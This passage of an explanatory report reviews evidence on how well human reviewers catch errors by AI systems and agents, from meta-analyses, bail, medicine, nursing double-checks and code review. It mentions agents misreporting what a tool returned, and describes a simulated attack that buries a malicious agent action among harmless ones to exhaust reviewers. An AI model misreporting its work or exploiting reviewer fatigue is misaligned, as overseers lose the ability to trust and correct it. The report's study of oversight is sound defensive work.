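The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. An agent that misreads the refund rule at step 3 is likely to make several more mistakes as a result. Errors would then be concentrated in fewer tasks, so fewer than 39.5% of tasks would go wrong, but each of those would contain more errors. The reviewer's misses would be concentrated too, because a reviewer who accepted the misreading at step 3 has little reason to question step 4. The calculation also leaves out mistakes that the agent notices and repairs.

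### People with AI, compared with either alone

The largest body of evidence on how reviewers perform comes from experiments that compare people using an AI system with people alone and with the system alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used AI that predates today's language models. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results concern AI advice rather than actions taken by an agent.

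The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means people with AI did better.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
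|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This would look like a success in a study that compared assisted people only with unassisted people.

The effect of combining people with AI depends largely on which is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, the combination outperformed both people and AI alone when people were better (+0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54) but still better than people alone. If this pattern holds for agents, a company whose agent outperforms its clerks would make fewer errors by having the clerks use the agent, and fewer still by letting the agent decide.

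The difference was large in one of the experiments, which kept the participants, the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across its tasks. Two of those tasks were spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. On the bird task, only 10% of answers were still wrong after human review, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. On the hotel review task, errors rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

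This weakens the case for keeping a reviewer as agents improve. An organisation usually automates a job once the system does it at least as well as its staff, and in that situation reviewer and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone. A reviewer can avoid this if they know something the system doesn't, or if they are better than it on certain kinds of case, even if they are worse on average.

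Results varied enormously between experiments, so the pooled averages don't predict the effect in any particular workplace. People working with AI did worse on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27 against the better of the human or the AI alone) than on tasks that involved creating something (+0.19, not statistically distinguishable from zero). Approving or rejecting an action is a choice from a fixed set of options. The researchers also argue that results might have been better if the AI had handled only the parts of a task at which it was clearly superior, but only 3 of the experiments had divided the work in advance.

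The 2026 analysis has its own weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the −0.35 is based on less than a tenth of the data. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study. The new estimates resemble the old ones, which is some reassurance that the agents didn't make a large mistake.

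In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. People also gained more when the AI explained its answer, but explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses, because the experiments that used explanations may have differed from the others in many ways.

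Neither analysis isolates the effect of human review, because human-AI combinations include drafting a report with a language model as well as approving a refund proposed by an AI. Studies in which a person could change an AI's finished recommendation come closer to measuring that effect.

### Allowing people to adjust a prediction

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared people who could adjust a prediction with people who couldn't. The 292 participants, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, estimated how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using profiles that gave nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and region. For each block of five profiles, they chose between predictions from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers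 randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the chosen prediction unchanged and 184 to a version in which they could change it first.

Participants who couldn't change the algorithm's prediction chose the algorithm in 66% of cases. Letting participants change the prediction raised this share by 7 percentage points but made the final predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4.

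The participants changed 63% of the predictions, even though the number was already filled in and submitting it took no effort. But they didn't concentrate their changes on the worst predictions, those at least 26 percentiles off. They changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and when they did change one, they moved it by less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

The loss of accuracy is small, about 3%, and the reviewers had a hard task. They weren't experts on American schools, they got no feedback, and they saw the same facts as the model. When the model was badly wrong about a student, the student was probably unusual in some way that the profile didn't show, so nothing on the screen would have revealed the error. The experiment is therefore a good guide to reviewers who know nothing that the system doesn't, such as a clerk who sees only the agent's summary, but a poor guide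 to a clerk who can open the customer's account and look up the original payment.

People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could overrule it. Those who could adjust predictions were also more confident in what they submitted, although the result was less accurate. This is a small-scale example of the pattern that worries Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies legitimise the use of faulty algorithms. But these participants were choosing between an algorithm and a stranger's estimate in 2021, with a few Swiss francs at stake. An organisation deciding whether to let an agent handle its large refunds has much more to lose, and might check more carefully whether its reviewers catch errors.

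### Judges who override an algorithm

Judges are experienced decision-makers and often have information that an algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received advice from a simple points-based algorithm, a much older kind of system than a language model. It scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judge then made the decision.

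The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

The overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within a shift, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used those judges' results to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had made the decisions. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate, so that lenient judges didn't look worse just for releasing more people.

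On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, these judges released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release.

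Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants, and their years of experience didn't distinguish them either. To tell the groups apart, a manager would have had to check whether their overrides were right.

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones with confidence, so the study supports claims only about the group. Judges' pursuit of aims other than preventing misconduct is a less likely explanation for the results, because the law in that city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct and the researchers got similar results with several definitions of it. The study compares judges who have an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show that they do worse than judges without one. Angelova and colleagues cite earlier research in which such algorithms substantially outperformed judges working alone.

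A recommendation can also change the decision of the person checking it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the explanation that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the algorithm recommended it. If so, a judge who agrees with the algorithm isn't providing a fully independent second opinion.

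### Experts who check a language model

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with a language model that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the model's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

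The researchers had replaced some of the model's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points. They kept only errors that someone could verify from the video, which left 26. In the instructions, they warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention altering any scores.

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. They rarely revised their own scores. They did better on a measure that uses the full range of their agreement ratings. Given a random planted error and a random correct score, they would have agreed less with the error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts can detect unreliable output instead of accepting it blindly. That is true on average, but an approval gate requires a yes-or-no decision, and by that standard the experts missed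 more than half of the errors.

Conditions were favourable in some ways, because the experts had already formed their own opinion, the errors were large, and the evidence was in front of them. About a quarter of the scores in this comparison were wrong, so the experts met errors often. If they caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates, but the model were wrong only 2% of the time, 1,000 cases would produce about 9 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If every false alarm led the expert to replace a correct score with a wrong one, review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than 18.5% of the time. If alarms led to a second look instead, the main drawback would be the extra time.

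The experts' average scoring error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points with the model's help. The model alone was off by 0.55 points, so it apparently did better than the experts it helped. Both results match the pattern in the pooled experiments. But the comparison favours the model, because the researcher who set the correct scores had read the model's comments, and because the model's figure covers more of the scores than the experts' figures do. The model was about as accurate as a typical expert when measured against a consensus of the experts' unaided scores. All of these estimates are rough because the study used only 12 videos and 12 experts.

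Results from medicine are more encouraging about review, though they leave out an important comparison. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists assessed patients with and without help from AMIE, an experimental medical language model. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, nine cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected disease of the heart muscle. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up content, in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists usually identified these, and their assessments with the model contained fewer errors overall.

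That supports giving cardiologists the model, but the trial didn't test the model on its own, so it doesn't show how much their review improved on the model. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it would leave out any made-up finding they didn't notice. Counts of natural errors generally have this problem, which is one reason planted errors are more informative about detection.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinics used the system between July and September 2024, so the model is old by current standards. Clinicians could amend their notes after seeing its suggestions. A panel of independent physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 ended up in the final record.

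The clinicians therefore kept out 48 of the 115, or about 42%, close to the share of planted errors that the teaching experts caught. This may overstate how much they detected, because they left their notes unchanged in 62% of all cases and may have kept out some harmful advice only by ignoring the system's advice altogether. The system removed all of the risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases, more than the 67 in which harmful advice reached the record. The counts don't measure how serious each harm was, so they can't establish that patients were better off.

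Reviewers may do much better when they know what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from conversations, reports that human review sharply reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition. A clinician who took part in the conversation can compare the draft with their memory of it, much as a clerk can compare a refund with the original payment. Omissions are still harder to find than false statements, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

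### Approving an action before it happens

In all of these studies, the AI produces a score, a prediction or some text, and nothing happens until a person uses it. But when a person approves an agent's proposed action, the agent carries it out. A clerk who approves a refund may have no later chance to notice that it was wrong. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about approval gates for agents.

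Hospitals have used a similar gate for decades. Before a nurse gives a patient certain medicines, a second nurse has to check the details. The action is often irreversible. The comparison is limited because nurses make different mistakes from language models, and a colleague may be harder to contradict than a computer.

There is little good evidence that double-checking medication works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

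The most detailed figures come from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), in which observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

| | Double-check required | Double-check optional |
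|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| What nurses did | 92.5% primed check, 1.0% independent check, 6.5% incomplete or none | 26.3% chose to double-check |
| Odds of an error with a double-check | 11% lower (from 35% lower to 21% higher) | 29% lower (from 5% to 46% lower) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something that may influence the answer, such as the dose the first nurse calculated. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without that information.

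Where the hospital required a double-check, the study found no significant reduction in errors or in their potential severity. Nurses almost always complied, so there were only 231 doses without a full check for comparison, and the data are still consistent with a reduction of up to a third in the odds of an error. But a large benefit, such as catching 80% of errors, looks very unlikely.

Optional checks were associated with fewer and less serious errors. Nurses may have checked when they doubted something, and so paid more attention. The nurses who chose to check may also have been more careful in general, in which case the checks themselves prevented fewer errors than the association suggests. The study didn't assign checks at random, so it can't separate these explanations.

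An approval gate for an agent nearly always produces a primed check rather than an independent one. The agent proposes refunding $989.70 to the Mastercard, and the clerk confirms it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes the same arrangement in a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see the system's assessment and press one button to validate it or another to modify it, without first recording their own judgement. An independent check of a refund would require the clerk to look up the payment method before seeing the agent's proposal. Only 36 of the required checks in the nursing study were independent, too few to show how much better that would be.

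Staff may also skip most of a required check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared a drug among planted hazards, the median participant performed one of the seven items on the double-check list. Between 55% and 63% of participants identified an error, depending on its type. These rates are close to the 60% in the illustrative calculation, but people in a simulation probably expect something to be wrong.

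On the children's wards, each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. That is nearly three working weeks of a nurse's time spent on required checks that were almost never independent.

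## Why reviewers miss errors

The experts who checked scores for teaching videos and the clinicians in Kenya missed more than half of the errors they could have caught. Some causes of such misses weaken when a reviewer has more time or better information, but others may grow stronger as the agent improves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as a clerk would by approving the tablet refund to the Mastercard. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of this bias and of complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works.

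An approval gate mainly guards against wrong actions and can miss omissions. If a customer complains about two orders and the agent overlooks the second, the clerk receives no request to approve or reject for that order.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people's manual tasks competed with the automated task for their attention. A clerk who approves refunds between phone calls is therefore probably more prone to complacency than one who only approves refunds.

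### A wrong grade from a colleague or from an AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts follow wrong advice more readily when they think it comes from an AI. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated which were correct. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

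The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
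| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers ended up 22% further from the fair grade if they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had suggested it. This figure is adjusted for subject, county and the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from about 8% to 36%, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

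For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference. The interval for that estimate includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

The label isn't the main reason the final grades were wrong. Even though the list showed them which answers were right, teachers who thought a colleague had given the overly harsh grade still ended up 1.38 points from the fair grade on average, nearly half of the original three-point error. When the suggested grade was too lenient, nearly two-thirds of the error remained. Some of the remaining error probably reflects teachers' own ideas about marking. No group graded the same work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how strongly the suggested grade influenced teachers.

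Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI look more competent. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the effect. But the teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper is also inconsistent. It attributes the effect to the AI's higher perceived ability, but reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations.

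The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not significant among teachers who were older, had only a bachelor's degree, taught science subjects or felt less confident. The intervals for some of these groups overlap, so this is weak evidence that younger or better-educated reviewers are worse. The results also don't support the idea that being good with technology protects someone from automation bias.

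Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey that took about seven minutes, and no real student's grade was at stake. If the pattern carries over to refunds, clerks would be especially reluctant to correct an agent that wrongly refuses a customer. A shop that tested its clerks only on overpayments would miss this reluctance.

People sometimes discount AI output when they shouldn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. A reviewer who gives AI output too little weight will tend to change correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

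The bias can also weaken when people expect errors. In experiments described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning reduced how much participants picked up an AI's bias. In one experiment, 93% of warned participants later reported noticing errors, compared with about 82% of the others. But a warning isn't enough by itself, since the experts who checked the teaching-video scores had one too.

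### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* with an artificial version of baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later study of the same effect, the share of tools they missed rose four-fold when the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%.

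Professionals can also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a summary of the study, reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in normal work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of them in the session. The radiologists may also have been more careful in the session because they knew it was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

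Reviewers may miss a rare type of error even when errors in general aren't rare. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A clerk might likewise get good at spotting refunds that are $10 too high and still miss the rare refund that goes to a fraudster's account.

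Psychologists disagree about the extent to which these misses are failures of perception. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of their mistakes. A clerk who approves a payment by reflex could also benefit from a chance to correct the decision, but only before the money is sent. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

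Researchers have found it hard to stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and others, including putting two people on the same search and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one worked, which was to add short runs of searches with frequent targets and feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. Incentives may help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although rarity affected detection more than reward did.

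### What this means for a more reliable agent

A more reliable agent may leave its reviewer catching a smaller share of its errors. The mammography results can illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose a reviewer misses 12% of errors when an agent is wrong in 10% of cases, and 30% when it is wrong in 1%:

| Agent's error rate | Errors per 1,000 cases | Caught | Missed | Reviews per error caught |
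|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 88 | 12 | 11 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 143 |

Customers are better off with the second agent, because only 3 errors reach them instead of 12. More errors would reach them only if the reviewer's miss rate rose by a larger factor than the agent's error rate fell. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer, but the miss rate rose only four-fold. However, with the second agent, the reviewer must do 13 times as many reviews to catch each error. An organisation that measured its reviewer on the old agent would also expect the reviewer to catch 88% of errors, rather than the actual 70%.

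None of these experiments involved code or payments. Approving payments resembles them more than code review does, because a clerk may glance at hundreds of similar screens a day for a mismatch that hardly ever appears. Code review is less like visual search because a reviewer may spend many minutes on one change, bugs have no characteristic look, and finding one requires working out what the program will do.

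The effect extends beyond still images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites findings that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare. Code reviewers' minds can wander too, so they probably miss more errors when errors are rare, but there is no good reason to assume a fourfold increase. Rarity should matter least when the reviewer has to compare two specific facts, such as the proposed and original payment methods. Even then, a bored clerk can skip the comparison, just as many hospital staff skipped the double-check list in the drug simulation.

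### Approval fatigue

Reviewers also have limited attention, and harmless requests use it up. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated reviewers and found that a system was less safe when it asked them about every action than when it asked about only some.

Turan labelled 125 possible actions of a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult. He counted 83 as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should be blocked. A language model scored the risk of each action, and the system sent actions above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. That reviewer starts out perfect, but becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews:

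$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the reviewer sees everything |
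|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 5 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day, and the reviewer catches every dangerous action when reviewing 25 or fewer. If the reviewer sees all 100, they catch about 56% of the dangerous ones on average. If software selects 25 actions for review, including 4 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches those 4, or 80%. But if the software selects only 2 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches 40%, and reviewing everything would have been safer. Sending fewer actions for review therefore helps only if the software is reasonably good at selecting the dangerous ones.

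Turan acknowledges that his result depends on the fatigue curve he assumed. If reviewers' reliability fell more slowly, or recovered after a break, reviewing everything could be the safest policy. Reviewing 64–72% of actions also isn't a sensible target for real agents, because about two-thirds of the actions in his model were dangerous, whereas most real agents' actions are low-risk. The model is useful for showing which facts matter, but it provides no evidence of how quickly people tire. Turan says the obvious next step is to measure the curve in real reviewers.

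An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In another of Turan's simulations, the reviewer again has a capacity of 25. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If it sends only 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time against either system.

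### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies reviewers at a mid-sized software company as their workload grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months, and by April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

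The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
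| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This is consistent with a limit on how much careful reviewing people can do. But a reviewer who approves without comment may have read the code thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than similar pull requests by the same developer in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers received more comments on average than those written by people, although developers merged the agents' pull requests faster. People can therefore look more closely at the AI-written changes they review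 while a growing share of changes gets no human review.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if reviewers had started letting through many changes that visibly broke the product, someone would have had to undo them.

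The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that reviewers still catch errors. The merge rate reflects decisions by the same reviewers whose care is in doubt, and it would stay high if they approved everything. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. A security flaw can stay hidden for years. Reverts also come after the changes they undo, so the revert rate looks lower when output is growing quickly.

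A flat error rate can also hide a growing number of errors. If 2% of changes are faulty and a company goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,000, it has 60 faulty changes a month instead of 20. He et al. estimate that AI use increased reverts per developer 1.4-fold, less than the 1.8-fold increase in all pull requests. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

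Even if quality did hold up, the study can't show why. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or AI-written code may contain fewer errors. Human review may also have removed few errors to begin with, in which case losing some of it would do little harm. The study also covers only one company, with enthusiastic management and unlimited AI budgets.

### One person, many agents

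The load on a reviewer grows further when one person runs several agents at once. If each of *n* agents asks for *q* decisions an hour, and a careful check takes *t* hours, the person can keep up only if

$$n \, q \, t \le 1$$

If each agent sends six requests an hour and each check takes two minutes, one agent takes up a fifth of the reviewer's time, and five take up all of it. If the reviewer adds a sixth, either the agents have to wait or the checks have to get shorter.

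*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports data on code review at 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the share of pull requests that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In a fixed set of active repositories, the share fell less, to a quarterly median of 40%, so part of the drop probably comes from changes in which projects the data include.

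Using AI doesn't seem to reduce review for everyone. AI-written pull requests had a lower review rate than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the data by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell. This could mean that reviewers paid less attention, or that they wrote as many comments as before but on longer changes.

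When agents pass work to each other, a mistake can also spread before a reviewer has answered the first request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it covers.

### Relying on the agent's own account

Even an alert reviewer with plenty of time can catch only the errors that the available evidence reveals. Let *v* be the share of errors that are visible in the material the reviewer sees, and *a* the share of those visible errors that the reviewer catches. The detection rate is then

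$$d = v \times a$$

If 60% of an agent's errors are visible in its summaries and a clerk catches 80% of those, the clerk catches 48% of all errors. With perfect attention, the clerk would still catch only 60%.

People reviewing an agent's action often work from the agent's own summary, which will probably repeat any misreading behind the action. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can also misreport what a tool returned. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are practical, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the fault.

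Reviewers can spot more errors when they have evidence from another source, such as the original payment record. This may be why the radiologists benefited more from contextual information than from the AI's predictions.

### Lack of expertise

A reviewer also needs to know what a correct action looks like. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that even experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. The developer can follow the code but may not know the mistakes typical of that language. This problem should shrink when people review only work they could do well themselves, but one of the main attractions of agents is that people can use them for work they couldn't do well themselves.

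At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers increased their output by about 86% after adopting AI, more than any group of engineers. The researchers suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. Years of experience may help a manager more in judging whether a feature is worth building than in judging whether an agent has handled a database error properly.

Some questions may have no agreed answer, even among experts. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions from the viewpoints of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. People might disagree less than these simulated reviewers did, but an organisation that hasn't defined which actions are unacceptable can't expect its reviewers to stop the same ones.

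### Skill loss

Expertise can also fade through lack of use, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators and pilots. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2025 observational study of experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that could become cancerous. After their clinics introduced an AI system that highlights these growths, the doctors found them in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it than before.

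The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced and didn't randomly assign doctors to use it, so it can't establish that AI caused the decline. The doctors' patients or workload may have changed over the same months. The doctors may also have kept their skills but searched less carefully because they were used to the alerts, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Finding growths without help is a different task from checking what an AI has found. Patients could still be better off overall if the AI found more growths than the doctors' own searches missed.

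The evidence of skill loss is more indirect for people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who learn a job with an agent from the start may never develop the skills to check it. A junior clerk who has only approved an agent's refunds may not know how to settle a complaint alone. Regular practice without the agent should help with both problems, though it uses some of the time the agent saves.

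Ordinary error figures won't reveal the loss, because the agent does most of the work. An organisation may discover it only when the agent breaks down and its staff have to handle the cases themselves.

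## What happened to human oversight in deployed systems

Researchers running an experiment make sure that reviewers see each case and have time to judge it, but in a workplace the employer decides how much time reviewers get, what they see on the screen and how welcome a refusal is. The two most important questions about each real case are whether a person had to approve the action before it took effect and whether the system should have had the power to take it at all.

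### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, used the car's recordings to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

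The software did all the driving along a mapped route. An operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. She was on the loop, meaning the car could act without her approval.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
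| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman crossing the road as something stationary or travelling along the next lane.

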